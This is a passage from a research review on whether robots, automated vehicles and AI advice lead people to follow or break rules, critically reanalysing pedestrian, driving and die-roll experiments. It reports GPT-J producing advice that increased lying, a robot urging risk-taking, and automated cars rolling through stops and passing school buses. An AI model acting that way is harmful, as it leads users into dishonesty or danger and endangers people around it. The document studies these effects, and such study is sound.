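People can make each other more cautious as well as bolder. In Chaurand and Dang's *Social Influence in Pedestrians' Road Crossing Behavior* (2023), participants decided whether to cross a busy street in an immersive simulator. Half did so alongside a confederate with the opposite attitude to risk, and these participants' crossing rates moved closer to the confederate's.

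### Strasbourg and Nagoya

How many people follow also depends on where they live. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (Pelé, Bellut and colleagues, 2017) covers 5,445 individual crossings, filmed at three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. Pedestrians crossed on red in 41.9% of the Strasbourg crossings and 2.1% of the Nagoya ones. Among people who reached the kerb while the light was red, 76.3% crossed on red in Strasbourg and 5.7% in Nagoya.

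When someone did cross on red, about twice as many people followed in Strasbourg as in Nagoya. The two cities differed much more in how often people crossed on red at all. So few people may cross on red in Nagoya partly because hardly anybody goes first. If so, a robot that went first could have more effect there than the low rate suggests. It might equally have no effect, if people in Nagoya see the robot as an outsider that doesn't know how to behave.

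When the light turned green, the first pedestrian in Nagoya set off later than the first in Strasbourg, but the others followed more quickly. Pelé and colleagues conclude that the Japanese pedestrians conformed more than the French on green and less on red, so we can't predict from people's general tendency to conform whether they will follow a rule-breaker.

Pelé and colleagues also think that the mere presence of other people discourages crossing on red. In an earlier study of people crossing alone, 67% crossed on red in France and 6.9% in Japan, both higher than in the new study. They suggest that people fear criticism more than a fine when others are present. This comparison is uncertain because the two studies may have counted crossings differently. If the earlier French figure covered only people who arrived on red, it should be compared with the new study's 76.3%, which would mean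 that French pedestrians were more likely to cross on red when others were present.

Jay, Lecouvreur and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Care About Social Control*, tested whether pictures of eyes would keep pedestrians in Strasbourg from crossing on red by making them feel watched. They hung pictures of an angry woman's eyes, a child's eyes or flowers above the pedestrian lights at three crossings, and also observed the crossings with no picture. Among 2,967 pedestrians, neither pair of eyes significantly reduced crossing on red, and people waited for less time under the child's eyes. The presence of other pedestrians did affect whether people crossed.

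A delivery robot with cartoon eyes might therefore do little to make people feel watched. But a photograph above a traffic light is a weaker social presence than a machine that rolls up and stops beside someone. Jay and colleagues also observed the crossings without signs in autumn and those with signs in winter, so the change of season may have affected the comparison.

### How one crossing leads to others

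Pelé and colleagues describe two ways one person's crossing can lead others to cross. In an information cascade, a pedestrian does what the people ahead did even though his own information suggests doing otherwise. In amplification, the chance that someone crosses rises with the number of people already crossing.

A cascade can start even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose the four people at the kerb each glance at the road, and each glance is right three times out of four. Before anyone looks, the road is as likely to be clear as not. The first woman thinks it is clear and crosses. The man next to her also thinks it is clear, so he crosses too, though he would have waited if he had seen a car.

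The next man thinks he sees a car coming, but two people have just acted on what they saw, and their looks were as reliable as his. Each of their looks triples the odds that the road is clear, and his own divides the odds by three. The odds of a clear road are then three to one, so he crosses. The last woman learns nothing from him, because he would have crossed whatever he saw. Even if she also thinks she sees a car, the first two people's looks outweigh her own, so she follows.

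The man who followed the first two people instead of trusting what he saw acted reasonably, since two people's observations are usually more reliable than one person's. But when a car is coming, the first two people will both miss it one time in 16, and everyone behind them will then walk into the road, including those who saw the car.

A robot could start a cascade sooner than a person could. If the people at the kerb believe its sensors are right 19 times out of 20, seeing it cross multiplies their estimate of the odds that the road is clear by 19. Someone who thinks he sees a car would still put those odds at more than six to one. The robot would then have more influence than two people, even if its sensors were much worse than everyone assumed.

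Pelé and colleagues found that people took longer to set off after someone who crossed on red than after someone who crossed on green, and longer still when many people were waiting. They hesitated less if they had been waiting a long time. *Modeling Pedestrian's Conformity Violation Behavior*, a study of Chinese crossings that models rule-breaking as an infection spreading through a network, also found that more people follow the first violator as the wait gets longer. If a robot crosses near the end of a long red light, several people may therefore be ready to follow it.

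In *Decision-Making Processes Underlying Pedestrian Behaviors at Signalized Crossings*, Pelé, Deneubourg and Sueur simulated how people follow each other across the road in France and Japan. They reproduced the behaviour with only two processes, imitation and each person's own motivation to cross. The simulation doesn't show whether an imitator has learned something about the traffic or about the rule.

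### Evidence about traffic or a lesson about rules

If a pedestrian follows a robot across on red because he thinks no car is coming, the danger is over once he reaches the other side. He may still believe that people ought to wait, and he will be as likely as before to wait at the next light. If he has instead learned that people here ignore red lights, he may cross on red at later lights too. The robot's company has reason to worry in both cases, but the robot has weakened a norm only in the second.

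Some evidence suggests that followers take the leader's crossing as a hint that the road is safe, then check for themselves. Pelé and colleagues think people may be slow to follow on a red light because they check the road before stepping off. They also cite observations by Faria and colleagues that some followers start to cross, decide it is too risky and go back to the pavement.

Another pedestrian's decision to cross can be a poor sign that crossing is safe. Faria and colleagues found that an oncoming car was much closer when the second or third person stepped out than when the first person decided to go. Pelé and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that crossing on red has eight times the collision risk of crossing on green, so followers have good reason to check for traffic themselves.

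The experiments with clothes are harder to explain as guesses about traffic, because a man in a suit can't see cars any better than a man in a faded T-shirt. Pedestrians might assume that a well-dressed man is more careful, which would make his crossing better evidence that the road is clear. Or they might conclude that respectable people cross on red here, and so learn something about the norm. Gueguen and Pichot point to a different explanation, based on research showing that people tolerate being physically close to high-status strangers and keep away from low-status ones. In that case, people might walk with the man in the suit without learning anything from him.

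To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to watch the same people at the next red light, with the confederate gone, because counting the people who cross behind a confederate can't settle it.

The explanations also lead to different predictions about robots. If followers mainly want to know whether a car is coming, a robot with good sensors could influence them more than a person does. If they want respectable company when they break the rule, a wheeled robot would have little influence.

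### Three robots at a two-metre crossing

In 2024, two researchers in Seoul published an experiment on whether people would follow robots or other people who crossed the street on a red light. In videos about 20 seconds long, a man waited at a red light with three confederates, who then either crossed or stayed. Each video ended with a close-up of the man's face. Thirty adults aged 23 to 35, half of them women, imagined being the man and said whether they would cross.

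The confederates were three people, three Temis or three TurtleBots. Temi is a personal assistant robot, which the researchers chose as the more humanlike of the two. The TurtleBot is a plain wheeled robot, and they added a box to make it look like a delivery robot. Both types only moved, at the same speed. Each participant saw all six combinations in random order, along with a control video.

The road was one-way, and the crosswalk was only two metres long. For safety, everyone in the videos crossed on green, but the researchers showed viewers a red light and then zoomed in so that the real light was out of sight. Because they couldn't control the traffic outdoors, they also asked participants to ignore how heavy it was.

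Participants who ignored the traffic, as instructed, had little reason to treat a robot's crossing as evidence that the road was clear. Any influence the confederates had on them probably came from a wish to fit in or a sense of what was acceptable. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the man behind the parked van, who follows a robot because he can't see the road.

### Similar totals but different influence

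The counts below come from the researchers' own table. The differences are calculated from those counts and don't appear in the paper.

| Confederates | Would cross after they crossed | Would cross after they waited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 77 percentage points |
| More humanlike robots | 18 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 47 percentage points |
| Plainer robots | 16 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 27 percentage points |

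The original table also gives each count as a percentage of all 180 answers, but two of these percentages are swapped. The table lists 4.4% for the four people who would cross after the more humanlike robots waited, and 2.2% for the eight who would cross after the plainer robots waited. The counts agree with the totals elsewhere in the table.

The researchers concluded that people conformed to robots much as they did to humans, but this fits poorly with the table, where the differences are almost three times as large for people as for the plainer robots. Eight fewer participants crossed when the plainer robots crossed than when the human confederates did, and seven fewer waited when those robots waited.

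To compare types of confederate, the researchers added together the answers given after confederates crossed and after they waited. The totals were 25 out of 60 for people, 22 for the more humanlike robots and 24 for the plainer ones, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.85). The conclusion rests on this test, which can't detect whether the effect of seeing a confederate cross rather than wait differed by type, because it combined the two conditions.

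But the totals measure only how often participants crossed, and perfect influence can produce the same total as no influence. If everybody copied one set of confederates, 30 participants would cross when the confederates crossed and none would cross when they waited, for a total of 30 out of 60. If everybody ignored another set, and half of the participants crossed whatever those confederates did, the total would also be 30 out of 60.

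A suitable test would compare the differences in the last column. The researchers found a significant result when they analysed all six combinations together, but that could come almost entirely from the large effect of whether the confederates crossed or waited. Across all three types, 58 of 90 answers were "cross" when the confederates had crossed, compared with 13 of 90 when the confederates had waited.

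The researchers' tests also treat the 180 answers as if they came from 180 different people, although each participant gave six. The totals allow a rough check that counts participants instead. Twenty-four participants would have crossed with the people and only one would have crossed when the people waited, so either 23 or 24 matched the people both times. By the same reasoning, between 14 and 18 matched the more humanlike robots both times, and between eight and 16 matched the plainer ones. Even at the top of these ranges, fewer participants matched the robots than matched the people.

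With only 30 participants, some of this could be luck. People's influence was 50 percentage points higher than that of the plainer robots, with a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 79 if the answers are treated as independent. It was 30 points higher than that of the more humanlike robots, but this difference is much less certain, with an interval of roughly 4 to 56. The robots seemed to influence participants, but probably less than people did.

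The results don't include the control video, so they don't show whether crossing robots made participants bolder or waiting robots made them more careful. Participants matched the confederates more often when the confederates waited than when they crossed, and the researchers suggested that a group of robots might encourage people to follow norms. But perhaps many participants would have waited anyway.

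Participants also only imagined crossing, as the researchers acknowledge. Like the Hamburg cyclists, they may act differently on the street from how they say they would. They saw several nearly identical videos, so they could easily have guessed what the experiment was about and answered accordingly.

No published experiment seems to have put a real robot at a real crossing, had it break the rule and counted who followed. Researchers have studied real pedestrians around automated cars, but mainly to see whether people become bolder in front of the cars, not whether they copy them. How much a robot would influence pedestrians on a real street is still unknown.

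### What participants thought of the robots

On seven-point scales, the participants in Seoul rated confederates of all types almost two points higher for morality when the confederates waited than when they crossed. The participants also considered the robots that waited more appropriate for their task and were about one point more willing to use them. The researchers suggest that a company could use its robots' good behaviour on the street as marketing, which would give it a reason to make them wait even if nobody copied them.

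Robots that crossed also scored about two points higher on a scale measuring whether they seemed to be malfunctioning or making a mistake. This could limit their influence, since someone who thinks a robot is broken has little reason to follow it. It might partly explain why fewer participants crossed with robots than with people, although the researchers didn't ask whether the people seemed to be making a mistake.

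The ratings also suggest that seeing robots cross on red didn't persuade participants that crossing was fine. More than half said they would cross after the robots had, but on average participants judged the robots less moral for crossing. If people react the same way on the street, a robot could lead them to cross on red without changing what they think they ought to do. It might still change what they think most people do, but the experiment didn't measure that.

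When the robots crossed, participants judged the Temis somewhat less harshly than the plainer robots, finding them more appropriate and being more willing to use them. When the robots waited, the type of robot made no clear difference. It isn't certain that participants favored the Temis because they seemed more human. The Temis scored 3.2 for human likeness and the plainer robots 2.9, both in the lower half of the scale. The researchers call that difference significant, but the test statistic they report, 0.63, is too small to support that.

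### Learning to help a robot

Robots might also set a good example. In *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) tested whether watching helpful acts makes people feel they ought to help delivery robots. They showed 210 adults in the United States videos of a simulated city in 2050, where robots and pedestrians share the streets. One group watched people help other people, another watched people help robots, and the third watched robots help people. All the acts were small, such as warning someone about a fast car, mentioning that a road was closed or picking up litter.

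Participants then imagined being in a position to help and rated how strongly they would be expected to. The scale ran from −10 (prohibited) through 0 (allowed) and 5 (encouraged) to 10 (required), so it measured something close to an injunctive norm.

Participants who had watched robots help people rated the duty to help a robot at 4.3 on average, compared with 2.2 for those who had watched people help robots and 1.6 for those who had watched people help each other. If participants had simply learned by imitation, the group that watched people help robots should have felt the strongest duty, because it had seen the behaviour being rated.

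Chi and colleagues think reciprocity explains the result, because people who see robots being helpful feel they owe robots some help in return. Alternatively, the helpful robots may have seemed more like members of the community, which would fit Jackson and Williams's view of how robots come to influence norms. In either case, participants weren't copying an act they had seen someone do to a robot.

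The robots' example also had little effect on what participants thought they owed other people. Ratings for helping a person averaged between 4.5 and 4.6 in all three groups, so watching robots help had about the same effect on these ratings as watching people help. Helping differs from waiting at a red light, but here the robots' conduct changed norms about robots without noticeably changing norms among humans.

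Chi and colleagues also asked participants, before and after they watched the helpful acts, how much the person or robot in the video was expected to help. The average rating rose by about 3 points for people helping people, and by about 1.5 for people helping robots and for robots helping people. As in Seoul, the example involving only people seemed to have the larger effect. However, every group watched someone being helpful, so we can't tell how much ratings would have risen just from asking the same question twice.

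Nobody in the study actually helped a robot, and Chi and colleagues say they don't know whether the change in beliefs would affect real behaviour or last beyond the session. The change might also weaken as robots become more common. Participants who were more familiar with delivery robots tended to think them more socially intelligent and so felt less obliged to help them.

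## How automated vehicles change the behaviour of people around them

People can react to an automated car in more ways than to a robot waiting at the kerb. Drivers may share a motorway with it for miles, and pedestrians have to decide whether to step out in front of it. Some people may copy what the car does, while others may take advantage of its caution, which is behavioural adaptation rather than imitation.

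Researchers have looked for imitation mainly in how closely drivers follow the vehicle in front. They measure this as time headway, the time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point on the road. At 100 km/h, a one-second headway is a gap of about 28 metres.

### Driving beside a tight platoon

Automated lorries can travel in platoons with gaps of only 0.3 seconds, or about eight metres at motorway speed, because electronic links let them brake almost together. A human driver that close would have no time to react. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (2014), Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues tested whether people still follow more closely when they see platoons doing so. Thirty people followed a car along a simulated motorway beside platoons with 0.3-second gaps, beside platoons with 1.4-second gaps, and with no platoons.

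Participants kept significantly shorter headways beside tightly spaced platoons of lorries than beside loosely spaced ones, and spent more time less than a second behind the car in front. Imitation is a likely explanation, because they were following a car in their own lane and had no obvious reason to think the lorries in the other lane made a short gap safer. The effect didn't carry over from one platoon condition to the other, so anything they learned was short-lived.

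An earlier experiment suggests that drivers can follow the vehicle ahead more closely without changing their view of what is safe. Gouy, Diels and colleagues (2013), in *Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle*, asked 42 people to drive with and without platoons nearby, and after each drive measured the range of headways they felt safe with. That range stayed consistent, while the headways drivers kept changed with the traffic. Beside a platoon with 0.3-second gaps, their headways came very close to the shortest they felt safe with but didn't go below it.

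If drivers are imitating platoons, hiding the platoons should weaken the effect. *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator study by Schoenmakers and colleagues that supports this prediction. Drivers followed more closely when they drove next to a lane reserved for automated platoons. When a barrier partly blocked their view of that lane, their headways differed only marginally from those in ordinary traffic.

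Razmi Rad and colleagues tested 51 drivers on a simulated three-lane motorway where 43% of the vehicles were automated and travelled in platoons of two or three. When the platoons were scattered through the traffic, participants drove much as they did with no automated vehicles around. When the platoons had a dedicated lane, participants followed other cars more closely and accepted gaps up to 12.7% shorter when merging at on-ramps.

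The researchers concluded that drivers imitate automated cars once they see enough of them together in a platoon. But participants couldn't tell which cars were automated in the scattered traffic, whereas they knew from signs and instructions what the reserved lane was for. Knowing that the cars were automated might have mattered as much as seeing more of them at once. The change in following distance was also small. Headways were 0.058 seconds shorter in the lane beside the platoons than in the lane farthest from them, which is about a metre and a half at 100 km/h (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026, *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*).

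A Dutch experiment, *Social contagion when driving among automated vehicles* (De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, 2022), found a much larger change. Participants drove in simulated traffic where none, half or all of the other cars were automated. The automated cars kept headways of 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the simulated human drivers. According to Reddy and colleagues, participants' own median headway was 2.09 seconds with no automated cars, 1.70 when half were automated and 1.35 when all were. Only 17 of the 32 participants finished, because the simulator made the rest feel sick.

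Participants also set off faster at a green light when the cars in the next lane were automated. De Zwart and colleagues call all these changes social contagion, but some could be adaptation. The automated cars held their speed more steadily, so they were easier to follow closely. A driver can also tell that the light is green when the car in the next lane starts moving a tenth of a second after the change.

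Automated cars that keep longer gaps may make people more cautious. Reddy and colleagues describe a simulator study in which drivers among such cars lengthened their own headways from 3 to 3.5 seconds on the main motorway. But near the on-ramps, the same drivers shortened their headways from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds, perhaps because traffic there was heavier.

On real roads, the difference seems to be small. In data from Waymo's cars, which Reddy and colleagues also review, the average headway was 2.23 seconds for people following an automated car and 2.38 seconds for people following a human driver. The people behind a Waymo might have been copying it, or they might have trusted it not to brake suddenly. In a field test in China, drivers who believed in automated cars followed a recognisable one more closely, while sceptics stayed farther back. This difference disappeared when the car looked ordinary.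 The test had only ten drivers, so it is weak evidence, but the pattern suggests trust more than imitation.

### After the car hands back control

Drivers can also pick up habits from their own cars. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2020) tested this on simulated city streets with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Participants first followed a car themselves. Their vehicle then took over and followed another car at a headway of 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, before handing back control. Each participant experienced both headways, in varying order.

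The 28 drivers in the analysis kept an average headway of 3.78 seconds before automation and 2.7 seconds afterwards. Some of that drop may have come from getting used to the simulator, since nobody drove manually throughout. The comparison between the two automated headways is more reliable: drivers shortened their own headway by 1.25 seconds after the tighter setting and by 0.9 seconds after the looser one, a difference of about six metres at the speed limit.

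They did this although most of them disliked the tighter setting, and 84% disagreed afterwards that the system had kept a safe distance. They also didn't seem to notice the change in their own driving, because their answers about whether automation had affected it didn't match their measured headways. People may therefore sincerely but wrongly say that a machine hasn't influenced them.

It isn't clear that this was imitation. Half of the participants played a game on a touch screen while the car drove itself, and their headways fell as much as those of participants who were free to watch the road. The game players may have glanced up, and everyone saw the car ahead when they took back control, but if the effect depended on watching the automated car drive, it should probably have been stronger in those who watched more. Louw and colleagues favour the explanation that drivers got used to short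 gaps because nothing bad happened, and so came to accept more risk. If so, they learned about the danger of short gaps rather than about what other road users do.

### Cars that break a rule in front of other drivers

Breaking a rule at a junction isn't quite the same as keeping a short gap, and the best comparison for it is a study involving only humans. Sigelman and Sigelman (1976), in *Authority and Conformity*, observed 726 drivers at four junctions in Lubbock, Texas, where turning right on red was banned. Some drivers arrived alone and others behind a car that made the illegal turn. For some in each group, a uniformed figure stood at the corner.

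In the experiment, the uniformed figure reduced violations when nobody had set a bad example, but not after a car had turned illegally. The illegal turn also increased violations more when the uniformed figure was there than when it wasn't. Perhaps drivers who saw someone turn illegally in front of a uniform and go unpunished concluded that nobody was enforcing the rule. A driver who sees a robotaxi break a rule might conclude the same, whatever he thinks of robots. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an automated car making the turn.

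In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because a test version of its driver-assistance software let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour when the software detected nobody moving nearby. Tesla removed the feature with a software update and told the road-safety regulator that it knew of no crashes. The recall dealt with the risk of collisions and did not measure what other drivers did after seeing a Tesla roll through a stop.

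Such an effect would be hard to detect. Many people roll through stop signs, and a Tesla with someone in the driver's seat looks like any other car. A driver behind it would probably have taken the rolling stop as another example of how people drive in the area. The software had copied a human habit and could have strengthened it without anyone knowing a machine was involved.

Waymo's robotaxis are easier to recognise. In December 2025, the company recalled the software in about 3,000 of them because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such violations, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, opened an inquiry in January 2026. Passing a stopped school bus is more serious than a rolling stop because a child may be about to cross in front of it. Regulators were concerned about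 the danger to those children, and again nobody seems to have measured whether human drivers copied the robotaxis. Researchers could use school bus cameras, which also record human drivers, to compare how often people pass stopped buses on routes with many robotaxis and on routes with none, before and after the robotaxis arrive.

### Why a safer car can invite jaywalking

The pedestrian's choice in front of a car is partly a bet on whether the car will stop. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, illustrate this with made-up values. Waiting costs a pedestrian 1 point of lost time, walking in front of a car that stops gains her 1 point, and being hit costs her 1,000. If the car stops with probability p, stepping out is worth

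p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1,000)

Stepping out is better for a pedestrian than waiting, which is worth −1, only if p, the probability that the car stops, is above about 99.8%. If human drivers stop 19 times out of 20, stepping out is worth about −49 and she should wait. If an automated car stops 9,999 times out of 10,000, stepping out is worth about 0.9 and she should go. She steps out because the car is so dependable, and the ethical arguments for letting cars break traffic rules don't affect this calculation.

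Şahin and colleagues tested the idea in virtual reality with 36 people. Participants delivered pizzas across a busy virtual street by walking the length of a real room. In each round, a gap of about three seconds opened in the traffic, and they could either cross in front of the next car or wait until all the cars had passed. Sometimes they earned a bonus point only if they crossed in the gap.

The experimenters had told participants that automated cars would always stop, while human drivers might not. Participants could gesture to ask a human driver to stop, which worked half of the time. When they didn't know what the human driver would do, the estimated probability that they would cross was 26% in front of a human-driven car and 73% in front of an automated one. A second analysis compared automated cars with only those human drivers who stopped or would have stopped if asked. The figures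 were then 72% for human drivers and 71% for automated cars. The lower risk of crossing in front of automated cars therefore seems to explain the jaywalking better than any special disregard for machines.

The second comparison isn't perfectly fair, because participants had seen the human driver flash the headlights to agree, while they took the automated car's behaviour on trust. The instructions also made the first result likely. Şahin and colleagues gave them so that participants would act like people who have lived with cautious cars for years. The experiment shows what people may do once they are sure a car will stop, but not how many will ever be that sure. Participants also faced no risk of injury.

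Still, the result counts against any simple rule that compliance encourages more compliance. A car that obeys every traffic law can increase rule-breaking around it by making it less risky. The car's example might persuade a few people to wait at the kerb, while more people cross because they trust it to brake. Anyone who judges a machine by how much people copy it would miss this effect, since the jaywalkers are doing the opposite of what the car does.

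This doesn't mean that cars should be less willing to stop. Someone who steps in front of an automated car that reliably stops usually only delays it. The greater danger is that she makes a habit of it and steps in front of a human driver, or mistakes a human-driven car for an automated one. Şahin and colleagues mention a proposal for automated cars that would intrude slightly on pedestrians' space, enough to be unpleasant without risking a serious crash. Such a car would break a norm of courtesy to uphold a rule about crossing.

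Enforcement may also discourage people from crossing. Participants' estimated probability of crossing was 38% when they were alone and 16% when a virtual police officer stood nearby, although the officer stopped people only half of the time. A mother and child waiting at the kerb made no overall difference, unlike the real children in Hamburg. In the comparison where human drivers would stop, the pair made participants about 19 percentage points less likely to cross in front of a human-driven car, but had almost no effect on crossing in front of an automated one. If that holds on real streets, dependable cars could weaken people's habit of behaving well in front of children. However, this is one of several results the researchers explored, and participants may not have felt a need to set an example for a cartoon child in a game.

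Drivers may take similar advantage. Soni, Reddy and colleagues ran a field test on a quiet road in the Netherlands for *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022). In the test, 18 people driving their own cars met a test car that sometimes carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. The same professional driver always drove the test car, keeping his hands low on the wheel when it was supposed to be automated.

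Participants waiting to pull out gave a hand signal at the last moment they would still go. They accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the car when it appeared to be automated, and they left less room in front of it after overtaking. The car drove much the same either way, so it offered no new behaviour to imitate. Participants seem to have acted on what they believed an automated car would do for them. They went even closer when the researchers had told them good things about it. A company's advertising could therefore change how people drive around its cars before those people have seen how the cars drive.

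### Learning from other people how to treat the cars

People's adaptations to automated vehicles can spread by imitation. Suppose a boy discovers that robotaxis always stop for him and starts walking out in front of them. His classmates could copy him without testing the cars themselves, and the cars would then have changed the classmates' behaviour indirectly.

A virtual-reality study by Xiaoyuan Zhao and colleagues in Australia and France supports the second step. They studied how pedestrians learn to respond to automated cars with external displays, which might show that the car is giving way. According to QUT, the Queensland university where Zhao did the research, participants followed the displays better when other pedestrians behaved appropriately. When others behaved misleadingly, participants also copied them, and found the displays harder to understand and trust.

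The influence disappeared once participants had become familiar with the displays. This looks like informational conformity, and it suggests that the first weeks after robotaxis arrive in a city matter most, because few people have experience with them yet. But familiarity won't necessarily undo what the boy's classmates learned from him. If the cars do stop every time, the classmates' own experience will confirm it.

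### Driving assistance and giving way

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) examined what happens when a machine only helps with the driving and two people still have to sort out who gives way. According to Sony CSL's *Reciprocity in hybrid systems of humans and machines*, 300 people in 150 pairs drove real robotic vehicles by remote control over a live video link.

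Two drivers who meet repeatedly can both do well by taking turns, but each has to trust the other to return the favour. In an experiment, automatic braking made players more willing to give way, while automatic steering made them less willing. Players with automatic steering put their own gain first, and according to Sony CSL, they never developed a pattern of mutual favours. The effect continued after the researchers switched the steering assistance off. Letting players communicate generally encouraged mutual concessions, but it didn't help those with automatic steering, because they hardly communicated.

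Shirado and colleagues think the difference lies in whether the assistance supports a person's choice or replaces it. A driver whose car brakes by itself still has to decide whether to let the other person through, but if the car steers itself out of the way, she has nothing to decide and the other driver has no favour to return. An unwritten norm then fails to develop because people no longer need it. This differs from imitating a machine or taking advantage of a cautious one, and it can happen without anyone breaking a traffic law.

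A follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a more realistic setting would protect the norm. Realism made people communicate and return favours more, but automatic steering outweighed this effect when the two were combined. Both realism and automatic steering improved players' performance, so a carmaker that measured only performance would have counted the steering assistance as a success.

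## Whether an AI's words move people across a rule

People can copy a robot that crosses on red, but an AI assistant can usually influence them only through words. It might tell a user that nobody will mind if he parks in a loading bay for ten minutes, and he may then break the rule. This influence is easier to test than whether people copy a robot at a crossing, because researchers can put words on a screen and record what people do next.

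### Advice to lie about a die roll

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point reported was worth 50 pence, up to £3 for a six, though only a tenth of the participants, drawn at random, were paid. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average about 3.5, so how far a group's average rises above that shows how much its members lied.

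Most participants first read a short piece of advice written by either a person or GPT-J, an early open-source language model. The researchers collected the human advice from 367 other people, some of whom could earn £3 if their reader reported honestly, and others if their reader reported a six. They then trained GPT-J on this advice to write both kinds. After two people had screened the texts for coherence and clarity, the researchers used 20 texts of each kind from each source. They told half of the readers whether a person or an AI had written their advice, and told the other half only that either was equally likely.

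The table shows the average report in each group. Leib and colleagues' regression results supply three of the averages for named sources.

| Advice | Source not named | Source named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | – |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 4.61 |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 4.58 |

People lied a little even without advice, reporting die rolls that averaged about 0.5 above the 3.5 expected from honest reports. Dishonest advice more than doubled that excess, to about 1.1. Without advice, 21% of participants reported a six. When participants were not told the source of the advice, 32% reported a six after dishonest advice from the AI and 39% after dishonest advice from a person. Honest advice made no clear difference, although the average could have fallen by almost half a point before reaching 3.5.

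Naming the source made no clear difference either. Participants who didn't know the source guessed it correctly 401 times out of 803, no better than chance.

This last result is narrower than it may seem. Participants who didn't know the source had still read that it might be an AI, so nobody simply assumed that a person was advising them. Those who knew it was an AI had also read that it learned from other participants' advice, so they could have taken what it said as a summary of what people thought. A label that said only "written by AI" might have had a different effect.

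GPT-J had learned its dishonest advice from people who stood to gain if their readers reported a six. Leib and colleagues also tested advice from people who would earn the same amount as their reader, and from GPT-J trained on those people's advice. Reports were again higher than those of participants who got no advice, though the increase after AI advice whose source wasn't named could be chance (p = 0.066).

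### An excuse or a lesson about norms

Most people would like the extra money but also want to think of themselves as honest, and Leib and colleagues suggest that advice to lie gives them a welcome justification. Someone who has rolled a two and is tempted to report a five doesn't need to learn anything from the advice, only to hear that lying is fine. This would explain why honest advice had no effect, since people don't need a justification for reporting the true roll.

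In norm learning, by contrast, a participant takes the advice as evidence of what people do or approve of, and changes his beliefs to match. If this fully explained the results, honest advice should have reduced lying, unless participants already knew everything it told them. Later behavior could also help distinguish norm learning from excuse-making, because someone who has learned that most people lie in this task may lie again without further advice, whereas someone who only had an excuse may need another one.

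After reporting their rolls, participants rated from 0 to 100 how common, appropriate and justifiable it was to report a higher number than one had rolled. Among those who knew the source, readers of dishonest advice gave higher ratings than readers of honest advice: 76 versus 67 for common, 34 versus 26 for appropriate and 41 versus 28 for justifiable. The first two ratings correspond to a descriptive and an injunctive norm, so the advice may have changed people's beliefs about norms as well as giving them an excuse.

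The ratings can't settle which account is right. Participants gave them after reporting their rolls, so those who had lied may have then decided that lying was common and excusable. The questions also covered only the die roll, and people who consider lying normal in an online experiment may not feel the same about an expenses form.

Participants held themselves mostly responsible for their reports. On a scale from 0 (the participant was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), the average was 28, and it was about the same for human and AI advisers. Participants who assigned more responsibility to the adviser didn't report higher numbers. If the advice was an excuse, it seems to have made the lie easier to justify rather than given people someone else to blame.

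If the licence account is right, an AI assistant may influence users much more by telling them they can ignore minor rules than by reminding them of those rules, which may have little effect. Keeping to ordinary rules by default would then be worthwhile mainly because it avoids doing harm, and less because it sets a good example.

Encouragement can also keep people taking risks after a loss. In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues used a game in which players earn money with each pump of a balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts. Assembly's *'The Robot Made Me Do It'* reports that people took more risks when a robot encouraged them than when nothing was there to influence them. In a statement from the University of Southampton (2020), Hanoch said that players in the control condition became more careful after a balloon burst, while those encouraged by the robot kept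 taking as much risk as before.

The game had no rule to break, and the robot was openly urging people on. But learning from bad outcomes normally helps limit small deviations from rules. A pedestrian who has just had a near miss will probably wait at the next red light, but he may not if a voice in his earphones tells him he'll be fine.

### A question about an order the robot should refuse

A machine can seem to approve of an act without advising anyone to do it, as the robot did when it asked whose phone it should break. Two experiments from the same laboratory tested whether such a question changes what people think is acceptable.

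In the first study, *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018) asked 47 people in the United States to imagine a robot with some basic ethical training in front of two computers, both important laboratory equipment. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the right.

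When participants rated the act again, their average rating rose from 2.4 to 3.8, and their average estimate of the robot's view rose from 3.1 to 4.6. They also became more confident that the robot would obey. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice.

Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, therefore repeated the experiment with 60 other people and added a control group. About half imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer, as before. The rest imagined telling it to inspect the computer, and the robot asked which one. Ratings rose considerably more in the first group, both for participants' own views and for what they thought the robot believed.

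The researchers report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how likely the observed data are under two hypotheses. For participants' own views, the factor was 107, which means the results were 107 times as likely if the exchange about destroying a computer raises ratings more than the control exchange does as they would be if it doesn't. For the robot's supposed view, the factor was 9,398. The corresponding factors in the first experiment were 1,069 and 1,319.

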